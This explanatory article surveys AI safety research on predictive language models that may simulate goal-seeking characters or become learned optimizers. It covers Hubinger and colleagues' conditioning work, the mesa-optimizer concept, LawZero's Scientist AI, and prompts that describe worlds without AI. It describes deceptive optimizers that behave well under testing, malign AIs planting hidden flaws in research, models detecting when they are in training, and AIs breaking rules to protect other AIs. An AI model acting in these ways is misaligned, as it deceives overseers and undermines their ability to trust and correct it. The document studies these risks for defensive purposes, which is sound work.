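# Safeguards against simulated agents and learned optimizers in predictive AI models

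## How a model built only to predict can come to contain an agent

A predictor is a model that outputs an estimate of what comes next in a stream of text or observations. Weather models are predictors, and so is a large language model after its first and longest stage of training. Developers give such a model no goal apart from accuracy. Some AI safety researchers therefore think predictors are a safer route to advanced capabilities than agents, which are systems that choose actions to further some aim.

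A model trained only to predict text can still come to contain an agent. It may simulate one when it predicts the writing of someone with goals, or training may have shaped the network into something that pursues an aim of its own. Researchers have proposed safeguards ranging from restricting what users ask for to inspecting the network's internals, but a safeguard against one of these problems may not prevent the other.

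### Prompts, cameras and conditionals

A language model works on tokens, fragments of text about the length of a short word. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) writes the model as a conditional distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which assigns a probability to each token that might follow a given run of tokens. In pre-training, developers run the network over a very large body of text and score its prediction at every position. The score, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss. The trained network is called a base model. To generate text, a program draws a token from the predicted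 probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

Training a model to predict does not reward it for affecting the world. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) therefore treat an ideal predictor as "myopic", meaning that it makes the best prediction available at each step and never distorts an early output to make later ones easier to predict. This is an assumption about the trained network's behavior, which the loss encourages but does not guarantee.

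The conditional is whatever the predictor must take as observed, usually a prompt supplied by a user. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a prompt selects the possible worlds in which exactly those tokens appeared in the training data, and the model then predicts what else appeared in that data. These worlds are just possibilities that the model gives some probability. If a user supplies the first entry of a researcher's project diary and asks for the entry a year later, the model has to infer what plausibly happened in between. Inference also works backwards in time. For example, if somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure is very likely there today.

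This technique is limited by the model's "camera", an image taken from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Christiano and colleagues about a predictor that forecasts what a camera in a vault will show. If a thief replaces the diamond in the vault with a picture of it, the camera still shows a diamond. A language model's camera is the whole procedure that turns the world into training data. People write things, some of the writing reaches the internet, and developers scrape it, filter it and cut it into tokens. The model cannot be conditioned on anything that could never pass through that procedure, or give it as an answer.

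Conditioning on a fact (the diamond is in the vault) differs from conditioning on an observation (the camera shows a diamond). A prompt can only condition on an observation, which Hubinger and colleagues call an observation conditional. For example, a user can stipulate that a text headed "New York Times" exists, but not that the newspaper printed it.

It is fair to ask how literally to take this account. A reader of the forum edition by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues doubted that a network reasons backwards from observations to hidden causes. The reply was that such inference is a way to think about the network, with no claim that the network implements it.

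Most of the difficulties appear when a user asks a predictor to complete a technical report better than any yet written. The prompt consists of a title announcing the solution to a problem that nobody in the field has solved, the name of a respected institute and a confident opening paragraph. Hubinger and colleagues tried something close to this on a version of GPT-3.5. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that unfortunately no single solution exists. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the same title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote an introduction claiming to present a full solution.

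The longer title produced a bolder text, but nobody could tell from the text whether it was the model's best attempt at a solution or just what a report with that title would claim. The model had also been trained further after pre-training, which makes the result harder to interpret. The user of our predictor wants the report to be sound, but the prompt can supply only the observation that a report exists and looks sound. A brilliant team might have written such a report, but so might an author who had other reasons for wanting readers to believe it.

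### Predicting somebody who has goals

Andreas uses a toy experiment to explain why a model of text might contain something like an author. It involves an imaginary encyclopedia whose authors fall into three equal groups. One group believes a set of propositions A, another believes a set B, and the third believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and no label showing the author's group. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network on them.

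The network then wrote articles, of which 31 per cent fitted an A author, 33 per cent a B author, and 36 per cent only an author who believed everything. A linear classifier recovered the author's group from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the internal state at the start to the average for A articles, the network produced A propositions 89 per cent of the time, so the state also influenced what the network wrote. To predict the rest of an article, the network had to infer the author's group, though nobody had trained it to do so. The network as a whole was not an agent, because its articles contradicted one another.

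Real text is messier than this encyclopedia, and Andreas acknowledges that real models infer a writer's state less cleanly. His closest example from real text is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million product reviews. The value of a single unit indicated with 92 per cent accuracy whether a reviewer was pleased, and setting that value by hand changed the sentiment of the text the network generated.

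Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, introduced terms that many later authors use. It calls the trained model a simulator and the people and processes that appear in its output simulacra, only some of which are agents. The essay compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern both a person and a falling rock but have none of the person's goals. A simulated character is a simulacrum that is an agent, whether a real person, a fictional figure or an AI. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) apply much the same idea to chatbots. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) summarizes their view as being that a model in conversation role-plays an agent that the prompt specifies, and that much of the model's apparent goal pursuit comes from the role.

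Hubinger and colleagues go further in their 2023 paper and doubt that a capable model could predict well by simulating only one author at a time. What people write depends heavily on their surroundings, so the model also needs to represent those to some extent, in more detail near the author and less further away. Its prediction of the technical report therefore depends on who else is in the world, including any AI system that might have written the report.

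### Networks that search

Besides the worry that a model may simulate a character as part of what it predicts, there is a worry that the network making the predictions may itself be an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. The network it finds may occasionally be one too. The paper's term for such a network is "mesa-optimizer", and a plainer one is "learned optimizer". Its objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training, which may differ from the objective that the developers set.

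The definition depends on a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the searching. A learned optimizer is the network itself, insofar as the network implements a search, rather than a smaller agent inside it. The authors concede that the field has no general and precise definition of "optimizer", which makes it hard to say whether a given network is one.

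"Risks from Learned Optimization" makes an argument that is particularly awkward for predictors. Humans often act as optimizers, so predicting them well probably involves reasoning about optimization, and a network that can do that can perhaps reuse the same machinery to do its own optimizing. Training on human text may therefore make both simulated characters and learned optimizers more likely.

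### Four routes, and a test

In the character route, agency enters because the model is predicting an agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before considering a technical report's quality, the model gives a 99 in 100 chance that its author is human. A human would write a report this good once in a million tries, and an AI once in a thousand. The odds are then 0.01 × 0.001 against 0.99 × 0.000001, or about ten to one for an AI author. If the most likely such AI is malign, meaning that its aims would lead it to harm or manipulate its readers, the prediction is the model's best guess at what a malign AI would write. This can be dangerous even if the model is less intelligent than the author it predicts. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, nobody should trust a human who was doing their best to write as a malign superintelligence would.

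In the optimizer route, the network's own computation pursues an aim regardless of the prompt. Such a network might complete the report well because accurate prediction during training kept its aim intact, so low loss does not rule this out. The 2023 paper lists a deceptive agent among the internal structures that could explain a language model's performance, along with a plain predictive model and a loose collection of heuristics. It argues that deception is relatively unlikely after pre-training alone, because the goal of predicting is very simple to encode once a network has a model of the world, and replacing it with another aim would save little complexity.

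In the fine-tuning route, post-training (all training after pre-training) turns a model's machinery for predicting agents into machinery for pursuing its own goals. Hubinger and colleagues describe how this could happen when developers reward a model for helpful answers. At first the model predicts how a very helpful agent would answer. Gradient descent may then discard most of the detail in that prediction, because it earns no reward, and keep the core of the agent's optimization, which then selects the model's outputs.

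In the remaining route, the simulation-hypothesis route, the predictor gives weight to the idea that agents are generating its data in order to steer its predictions. Hubinger and colleagues call this anthropic capture. A predictor is safe from it if it uses one fixed, physical account of how its data was collected (these websites, scraped in these years). If it instead considers every process that could have produced the data, simulations will be among them, and a future malign AI could run many simulations of the predictor to make it give the simulation hypothesis more weight. The prediction for page two of the report might then be whatever the simulation's operators would put there.

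A rough test can distinguish the routes by which a model comes to contain an agent. If the agency disappears when the prompt changes, it came from the prompt. If it persists across prompts but is absent from the base model, it came from post-training. If it is also present in the base model across prompts, it lies in the weights that pre-training produced.

| Route | Whose aim it is | What makes the agency vanish |
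|---|---|---|
| Character | A simulated character's | A different prompt |
| Fine-tuning | The post-trained network's | Undoing the post-training |
| Optimizer | The network's, from pre-training on | Only a change in the pre-trained weights |
| Simulation-hypothesis | That of agents whom the predictor's hypotheses place behind its data | A more ordinary prompt, if an improbable one gave the hypothesis its weight; otherwise only a change in the weights |

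The last row doesn't fit neatly because the hypothesis can become more probable in two ways. The predictor may give simulations a high probability from the start, in which case no prompt helps. Or an extraordinary prompt, such as the opening of a report better than any yet written, may be so unlikely to occur that a simulation looks like the best explanation for it.

Two cautions apply to the whole table. First, a deceptive optimizer would predict honestly on most prompts, so outputs that show no agency are only weak evidence against the optimizer route. Second, post-training may itself act as a conditional. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible, though uncertain, that reinforcement learning from human feedback merely selects a character the base model could already predict, an idea close to what is now called the persona selection model. Going back to the base model would remove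 such a character, but it would also remove machinery that had become part of the network itself, so the test cannot distinguish the two unless some other prompt displaces the character first.

### Hard cases

Suppose a base model is completing a fraudster's email, and the text it writes flatters the reader, invents an emergency and eventually asks for bank details. This is purely an example of the character route. If the same email appears in a bank's leaflet on common scams, the model will soon move on to advice for customers. The fraud did not come from any aim of the network's own, but a person who receives the email can still lose money.

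A model that predicts chess moves is harder to classify. To continue the record of a game between two masters accurately, the network may have to search through lines of play. Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2019 that a plain network trained to play well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. A predictor that did so would be a learned optimizer by their definition. Yet the objective of its search would switch sides with every move, and if the record were of two beginners, the network would have to predict blunders. The prompt sets the aim, so the agency comes from simulating the players, even if the network does this with a real search. The presence of a search is therefore a separate question from whether the network has an aim that persists when the prompt changes.

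The prompt also determines who the character is, sometimes in ways the user did not intend. Hubinger and colleagues note that in 1990 an exceptionally strong game would have suggested exceptional human players, whereas by 2022 it almost certainly came from a machine.

A network may also plan its own use of computation. No predictor can model the entire world to guess tomorrow's posts on a forum, so it has to select what to model. Hubinger and colleagues think that in practice every competent predictor will need some planning machinery for this, which makes it a learned optimizer "in some capacity". This planning happens under every prompt and is already present in the base model, so the test assigns it to the optimizer route. However, it aims at accurate prediction and uses the network's own resources to achieve it. They see two ways for this to go wrong. The network might search over possible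 algorithms for solving a subproblem and run one with a harmful aim of its own, and a pure predictor has no preference that would stop it. Or the planning might come to treat the rest of the world as another resource for making predictions. They doubt that behavioural tests alone could reliably distinguish a network that plans only over its own resources from one that also plans over the outside world.

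Some cases do not fit the test at all. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a forum essay, describes a hypothetical model that finds an especially good way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation in chats and repeat it in papers and blogs. These enter the next model's training data, where the computation that produces the explanation now lowers the loss. Training has therefore favoured a computation for its effect on the world, although no network intended that effect. Retraining will not remove this pattern, because retraining is what sustains it. Breaking the loop would require keeping the model's influence out of its successor's training data.

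## Asking only for textbooks, reference works and other text without characters

The easiest safeguard against the character route is to ask the predictor for textbook chapters, reference entries and proofs instead of chat replies, letters and speeches. This requires no new training. If nobody in the text wants anything, the model seems to have no goal-seeker to predict. An ordinary chatbot prompt, by contrast, makes the model predict what an AI system would say next. Hubinger and colleagues call this highly unsafe because nothing guarantees that the predicted AI is safe.

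### What counts as text without a character

Non-agentic content is text that a model can predict well without modelling anyone's pursuit of a goal. Text can be more or less agentic, and one could measure this by comparing the average loss of the best predictor that represents the writer's goals with that of the best predictor that ignores them. A smaller gap means the text is less agentic.

A multiplication table easily qualifies as text without characters. Arithmetic determines what follows "7 × 8 =". Some teacher had a reason to print the table, but once the model has seen the layout, that reason no longer affects what comes next.

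Most of an encyclopedia entry passes too, since the length of a river doesn't depend on what the writer wants. The choice of what to leave out may well depend on it, particularly in an entry on a company whose publicist has been editing the page. (The network trained on Andreas's toy encyclopedia had to infer what each author believed, but a belief is not yet a goal.)

A product manual is only partly suitable. Instructions for attaching a shelf to its frame depend on the shelf, but advice to buy only the maker's own ink cartridges depends on what the maker wants. An opinion piece is unsuitable because its writer chooses each point to persuade. A dialogue is usually unsuitable too, because it depends on what two speakers want, and their aims may conflict. However, a phrasebook exchange about the way to the station is so standard that a model could predict it from familiar patterns alone.

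Asking only for text without characters does not guard against learned optimizers. A mathematical proof contains no character who might try to manipulate the reader, but training a network to predict proofs could still reward it for learning to search. Anyone can check that a line follows from earlier lines without considering what the author wanted, but predicting the next line is much harder, because many lines would be valid and mathematicians choose ones that lead to the theorem. A model that accurately predicts new proofs may therefore have to search for a path to the theorem, much as a model that predicts master chess games may have to search for moves.

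### Getting the model to write a textbook

The argument for this safeguard depends on three premises: that a prompt can determine the kind of text the model predicts, that predicting that kind of text requires no model of a goal-seeker, and that an answer in that form can give users what they need.

Prompts certainly influence the kind of text a model produces, but much of the evidence in this debate is old and informal. Hubinger and colleagues took their samples from versions of GPT-3.5, a family of OpenAI models from 2022. They used "temperature zero", a setting at which the program always takes the most probable next token. In the pair described earlier, adding a research organisation's name to the title turned an evasive essay into one that claimed a solution. Both texts were first attempts, not cherry-picked. The base model mostly repeated itself at this setting, so it did not allow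 a clean comparison. An earlier draft used a future date instead of the organisation's name, but the researchers dropped that example when further tests left them unsure that the effect was real.

Another of their samples is more troubling for this safeguard, because the text is plain exposition with no speaker. Given only the title "The future of AI", the model wrote a bland article about automation, unemployment and misuse. When the researchers added "This article was written by" at the end, the model continued with "an AI writer", but when they put the same words directly under the title, it continued with "Sophia". The model may have inferred from its own prose that a machine was writing, or it may have learned that such a line at the end of an article mostly appears when the author is an AI.

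The sample illustrates how a prompt can specify the form of a text without specifying its author, but it is weak evidence. OpenAI had already trained this model further to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI. The researchers reproduced the output on the same day but got different text later, even at temperature zero, and suspected that the model had changed.

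Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model prompted for a textbook might instead predict a parody of one. "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could as easily be the title of an April Fools' post on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion takes place, as of a serious book. A parody is most likely when the model predicts a document written today, because no such textbook exists yet and a joke about one easily could.

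To make a parody less likely, Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on more observations. The prompt might show the textbook online on several different days, none of them April 1st, along with technical reviews, news coverage and cryptographically signed testimonials from researchers. Developers could also train the model on text with its web address and date inserted at random points. A user could then stop the model anywhere in a document and have it predict where the text came from, to check directly whether the prompt had worked. These labels can be wrong or forged, however. Hubinger and colleagues expect the parody problem to be minor, but adding observations has a drawback that matters elsewhere in their argument, because each one makes the whole prompt less probable, and strange explanations become more likely when a prompt is very improbable.

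A model given only the title of a textbook might treat it as a prompt for a language model. The internet contains many examples of such prompts, so the model might continue the title with what a person would add to a longer prompt, such as instructions about length and tone. Hubinger and colleagues expect AI companies to fix this for commercial reasons, since a model that only extends prompts is of little use. Post-training can cause a different problem, because the character trained into a chatbot can also appear in essays and reference entries where nobody asked for it.

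### Hidden authors

The most serious objection is that every text has an author, whose aims shape it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), an overview from the nonprofit research organisation LawZero, observes that agents write to persuade, entertain or coordinate. A model trained on their text therefore learns how agents pursue goals through language, along with facts about the world. This applies to textbooks too, because a textbook's author chose its examples and caveats, and may have wanted to persuade others in the field or sell more copies.

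This objection hardly matters for most textbooks. Hubinger and colleagues think that text written only by humans, even unusual ones, is probably fairly safe to sample from. The objection becomes serious when the most likely author is an AI, and an AI author becomes more likely as the user asks for a better textbook. A malign author could write in any form, and an impersonal chapter might even suit it better than a speech, because readers tend to be less suspicious of a textbook.

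The definition of non-agentic content doesn't protect against this, because it averages over the whole text while the harm may come from one small part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the author of a 2,000-token chapter on laboratory procedure has deliberately changed one temperature. A predictor that ignores the author's aims might incur 4 extra units of loss on that token and none elsewhere. Its average loss would rise by only 0.002, so the chapter would count as almost perfectly non-agentic, even though a reader who followed the procedure could be badly hurt.

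When asked for a reference entry, the model also keeps any ability it has to model authors. Pre-training on ordinary text reinforces this ability because it helps predict opinion pieces, dialogues and company press releases. If the author's aims affect part of the entry, a good predictor will take them into account.

One reply is to accept that a malign author may be present and restrict the output until such an author can do no harm. Hubinger and colleagues consider asking only for machine-checkable proofs, where a program rejects the whole proof unless it accepts every step. They doubt this would work, because people know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they want from a powerful AI, and the checker may have flaws, especially if a person also reads the proof. The objection is weakest for formats that leave the author little discretion, such as a multiplication table, because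 the author's aims can then hardly affect the result. But such outputs tend to be ones that people could already produce without advanced AI.

### Answers that need a reasoner

Some requests are easier than others to rephrase as requests for reference text. If a town wants to know about flooding, a chapter on flood defences can describe the options, their costs and how each has performed elsewhere, and the town can then choose. But a plan for the town's own river and budget requires somebody to weigh the options. A model that predicts such a plan is therefore predicting that person's work, even if the plan has a heading in the style of a manual.

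Language models often answer difficult questions better when they write out intermediate steps first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Hubinger and colleagues think the same safety concerns apply to these steps as to the model's other output. If the model is a predictor, its written reasoning is a prediction of how some reasoner would proceed, and trusting it requires knowing which reasoner the model is predicting at each step. A user who allows the reasoning therefore has the model predicting someone with a goal again, but forbidding it to keep the text impersonal gives up some of the model's ability.

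### Training without models of people

While the proposals so far change what users ask for, others change what the model learns, so that it would have little to draw on if a user asked for a character.

Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), urge AI safety researchers to put more effort into systems that do without "human models". The term covers any model that learns human values from what people say, do or approve of, and any model that imitates other aspects of human thought or behaviour. By this definition, a language model trained on the internet is a human model.

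One of their reasons for leaving out human models is that it makes an AI's work easier to check. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city and people find the design convincing. If the AI has no model of human approval, their approval is good evidence about the design. If it does have one, the design may be good at winning approval but mediocre at moving passengers, and it would be hard to tell the difference. They also expect human models to make agent-like subsystems more likely, because humans are agents, although they think the increase is small.

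The main counterargument is that overseers who inspect and correct a system's reasoning will teach it about themselves. A developer who insists on a system ignorant of humans may therefore have to give up human oversight, which might have made the system much safer. Whether that is a good trade depends on how good the oversight is. Oversight adds little safety if the system can easily fool its overseers, which it needs some understanding of people to do.

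Hubinger's 2020 essay *An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* describes a more specific version called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, inside an isolated environment. They would also use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal computation, to confirm that the model was not reasoning about anything outside that environment. The hope is that such a model would know too little about people to deceive them well.

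Compared with asking for textbooks, restricting the training data to such text makes the second premise far more plausible, because the model would lack material from which to build a goal-seeking agent. It makes the third less plausible. The model could perhaps propose a molecule, but not a trial that patients would agree to join or a policy that voters would accept. The data would also need very thorough cleaning, since physics problems feature people throwing balls off cliffs and scientific papers are written to persuade reviewers. Even with perfect data, the model could still learn to be an optimizer, and might be more likely to, because learned search would help most with hard technical problems. By adding transparency tools, Hubinger in effect concedes that restricting the subject matter would not be enough.

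### Textbooks written by other models

Microsoft's phi models are the closest thing to a test of training on textbook-like text, although Microsoft built them to make small models more capable, not to avoid agents. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first, phi-1, which has 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on about six billion tokens of web text that a classifier had selected for educational value, and about one billion tokens of textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5 had written. It solved 50.6 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs. This was a strong result for such a small model, and it suggests that instructional text can teach a useful skill.

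It is weaker evidence about agency. GPT-3.5, a chatbot model whose training had already given it an assistant's manner, wrote all of the synthetic pages. The hidden-author objection therefore applies unusually clearly to this data, even though it looked free of characters.

The paper on phi-1.5, a successor trained largely on synthetic textbooks about common sense and general knowledge, compares how several models continue a sentence in which an AI has just become self-aware and is about to say what it will do first. Falcon-7B, a larger model trained mainly on web text, wrote about killing people. In phi-1.5's continuation, the AI said it would try to understand the motives behind the instructions humans had given it. This AI is much nicer, but it is still a character that speaks in the first person and plans around what people think. A single sample proves little, but it suggests that textbook-like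 data can change which characters a model predicts without removing its ability to predict them.

Later phi models moved further from the idea. Microsoft trained phi-4, released in December 2024, on a mixture of synthetic text, web pages, code and books, then tuned it for chat. For the phi-4 reasoning models of 2025, it used worked solutions from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, so these models learned from text in which an AI works towards a goal. The model talkie is closer to the original idea. It was trained on old text, and its developers drew on old reference works to tune it.

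### "X is true" and "someone wrote X"

The most developed proposal keeps all the authors in the data but changes how the data presents them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded LawZero, and his collaborators described this design in 2025 as Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalizes it.

The system's central predictor takes a statement from the user and returns the probability that it is true, rather than continuing text. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the output is 0.05. A hidden author could convey far less through a number than through a chapter.

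Before training, a program rewrites the data in a step called contextualization. It records direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results as facts, in a syntax meaning "X is true". Almost everything else becomes a communication act of the form "someone wrote X", with the source and date attached. For example, "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun goes round the Earth" is true even though his claim is false. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio describes the step as turning statements that may be false into statements that are certainly true.

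Whenever the data contains "someone wrote X", the design requires the candidate explanations to include "X is true" as a latent variable, meaning that the model never observes whether X is true and has to infer it. In an invented example, a drug has a 10 per cent chance of working before anyone comments on it. Its maker would announce success with probability 0.9 whether or not it worked, so the announcement leaves the chance at 10 per cent. An independent laboratory would report success with probability 0.8 if the drug worked and 0.05 if it didn't. That report multiplies the odds by 16, from 1:9 to 16:9, which raises the chance to 64 per cent.

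The model treats the maker's wish to sell the drug as a reason to discount what the maker wrote, and never answers as the maker would. The same applies to claims that are repeated often. An ordinary language model trained on many pages claiming that the Earth is flat would learn to claim it too, but Fornasiere and colleagues expect a model trained on contextualized data to learn only more about the people who write such pages. This is almost the reverse of what Kumar and Garrabrant recommend, because the predictor needs fairly good models of people to judge how far to believe them.

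This approach also needs a rule about what users may ask. Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public query the system only in the factual syntax, and would also ban questions about how agents behave. The ban is necessary because a factual question can still make the model simulate a character. For example, a user could ask what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. The answer would be a fact about an imaginary chemist, but it would be as dangerous as the chemist's own advice.

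The two kinds of record are hard to tell apart. A temperature reading looks like a fact, but it usually enters a dataset because a weather service published it, which makes it something that someone wrote. If the program labels too many records as factual, whoever supplies the data can plant false "facts". If it labels too few, the model gets few examples of the factual syntax outside mathematics and hard science, and may not learn to use it properly elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues answer that the latent variables give the model practice in every domain, but they treat this as an assumption that experiments must check. They also give only a list of requirements for contextualization, not a finished algorithm.

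### Whether the predictor could still have aims

Contextualization addresses the character route. For the optimizer route, Bengio and colleagues rely on a requirement called consequence invariance, under which training may not reward or select a predictor for what its answers bring about in the world. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset. It can forecast the effects of an answer if asked, but those effects never feed back into the training run that produced the predictor. At deployment, a separate guardrail has the predictor estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a harm the designers have specified, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

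They then prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the odds of that harm too far even with the guardrail in place. They sort all possible predictors into bands with similar loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. This probability is then at most C × R.

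The mathematics is simple, but the argument depends on the claim that both quantities are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that a serious harm would require a great many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 safety-critical messages for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all. They stress that the figure is an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

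A learned optimizer would be the clearest exception to independence, because a single aim would produce all of the mistakes together. Such networks may be extremely rare among random ones, but if internal search helps a network to predict, training would tend to favour networks that search. The bound then depends on how often their aims turn out to be harmful. Bengio and colleagues include this possibility in C and argue that C should be small because no training signal points towards harm. Their argument is reasonable, but it isn't a measurement, and they acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either quantity. Red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately look for failures, could show that R is too large but could not certify that it is small.

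The bound gives less protection against the simulation-hypothesis route. Training aims at the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from the data and its starting assumptions. If those assumptions gave the simulation hypothesis substantial weight, a perfectly trained predictor would too. The proof treats overweighting the hypothesis as an error, but it has to assume that the ideal reasoner's own answers would be safe with the guardrail in place.

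LawZero has so far published more theory than test results for these ideas. The 2026 paper leaves the empirical validation of contextualization to future work, and project descriptions for MATS, a research training programme, list a "truthifier" that would split text into attributed statements as a planned component. LawZero also wants to use MATS projects to test whether such attribution reduces preference biases when agents have generated unreliable data. In a separate experiment described on its research page, which did not test contextualization, LawZero's researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a chosen sentence. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Since developers use similar disturbances during training, a model might be able to tell when it is in training, which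 would be useful to a deceptive optimizer.

In July 2026 LawZero announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia for training and evaluating core components at scale. The most important experiment here would compare two models trained on the same text, one with the attributions and one without, to see whether the first is less likely to adopt the aims of the people who wrote the text. Even if it is, other safeguards would be needed. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitated human drives may explain why some AI systems break safety rules to protect other AIs, but it still pairs Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls across the whole system.

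## Asking for predictions about worlds without advanced AI

A prompt that asks for a textbook doesn't specify who wrote it, and the danger is greatest when the most likely author is an AI. Hubinger and colleagues therefore propose that the prompt also describe a world without advanced AI, so that the predictor attributes the text to people. This is their main safeguard against the character route. Most of its difficulties arise because, if the prompt is too improbable, an AI becomes the best explanation for it.

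### Why excellent work points to an AI

In the earlier chess example, a very strong game was evidence of human masters in 1990 but of a machine by 2022. Hubinger and colleagues expect a similar change for essays, proofs and technical reports. As AIs write more of the internet, any given document becomes more likely to be AI-written. Excellent work also becomes evidence of an AI author as AIs overtake people at the task involved.

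A predictor can predict the output of a malign superintelligence even if its training data contains nothing by one. It only needs to represent the possibility that such an AI exists and might want to do harm, which people can already imagine. A prompt describing something that people rarely achieve makes that possibility more probable. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect models to predict the output of malign superintelligences before anybody builds one.

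In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger (cited by their forum names, james.lucassen and evhub, 2022) suggest why such an AI might write a safety report. An AI that has taken over its own world might expect people in other worlds to ask predictors for excellent safety research. It could spend a thousand years producing research with hidden flaws and lose little by doing so. If someone's prompt then picked out its world, its designs would reach people it could not otherwise influence. Even if this AI is only a possibility to which the predictor gives some weight, real people could read the predicted research and build from it.

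Without a remedy, asking a predictor for excellent work from the future is safe only if that future was already unlikely to contain malign AI. Hubinger and colleagues note that the method would then succeed only where things were going to go well anyway.

### Describing a world without AI

The easiest remedies deal with AIs that somebody might build before the date of the requested document. Adam Jermyn's essay *Conditioning generative models with restrictions* (2022) suggests asking what the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, will contain in five years. This needs no unusual prompt, and a user who thinks somebody could build a dangerous AI in that time can choose a shorter period. The prompt can also say that researchers concentrated on a particular problem, or ask what they later wished they had worked on. Making many such predictions in parallel would cover more topics,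 but none would contain more than five years of work in which each result builds on the last.

To get a longer period, the prompt has to describe something that slows AI development. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a disaster that destroys chip factories, a breakdown in supply chains, a sharp rise in the price of computing, or an "AI winter", in which interest and funding collapse. Their most extreme example is a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work for a long time. The users would read the survivors' research in the real world, where the war never happened. Jermyn prefers a milder scenario in which the United States bans exports of machine-learning chip designs. American companies design most of these chips and have them made abroad, so the ban would delay production by a few years while new factories were built.

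Jermyn's earlier essay, *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), proposes a much more ambitious prompt. It describes a world that banned research into machine-learning capabilities in 2000, restricted chips with more than 10,000 transistors and spent 2 per cent of its GDP on the alignment problem. After two thousand years under these policies, researchers publish a textbook on building safe superhuman AI, and others spend a century checking it by hand and with proof checkers. The user asks the model for the textbook's contents.

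In the follow-up essay, Jermyn assumes that a real model may handle only futures that continue from its training data, so the predicted world has to diverge from ours after that data ends. His prompt would start with the chip ban and then add gradual cultural changes, such as a religion that sees dignity only in the fruits of human work. The ban comes first because a sudden, coordinated change in human values would look like the work of an AI unless the prompt had already made AI very unlikely.

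Another option is to allow AIs in the predicted world but make them more likely to be aligned, meaning their aims are compatible with ours. The prompt could say that every major laboratory had adopted a safer way of building AI, or that laboratories were coordinating and testing their systems more carefully than they do in reality. Hubinger and colleagues object that the user has to know what the safer method is. A user who knew that could build the aligned AI directly.

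The prompt could instead contain news reports that a technique works, without explaining the technique in detail. If the training data leaves open whether the technique works, the reports should raise the model's estimate that it does. If the data already implies that the technique fails, the model will treat the reports as a mistake or a deception. Hubinger and colleagues think this approach makes more sense as a backstop. A prompt that describes a world without AI could add that researchers there favour a relatively safe method, in case the model predicts an AI in that world anyway.

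### The limit on improbable prompts

None of these prompts removes an AI that already exists when the prediction begins. Let q be the predictor's credence that a malign superintelligence already exists and would produce the observation in the prompt. Let h be the chance that humans produce the same observation if there is no such AI. The observation can then come about through the AI, with probability q, or through humans, with probability (1 − q)h. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from the AI is the AI's share of the total:

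posterior = q / (q + (1 − q)h)

Suppose q is 1 in 10,000. If humans had a 1 in 100 chance of producing the observation, the posterior is 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.009999), or about 1 per cent. If their chance was only 1 in a million, it is about 99 per cent. The posterior is higher in the second case because humans were much less likely to produce what the prompt described, even though the predictor's credence in an existing superintelligence was just as small.

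| Credence in the AI (q) | h = 1 in 100 | h = 1 in 10,000 | h = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |

When h and q are both small, the result depends almost entirely on their ratio, and the odds are about even when h equals q. A user who will accept a 1 per cent risk must therefore keep h about a hundred times larger than q, which limits how improbable a safe prompt can be. james.lucassen and evhub give an equivalent formula for the chance that the predicted world is "natural", meaning free of a manipulative AI.

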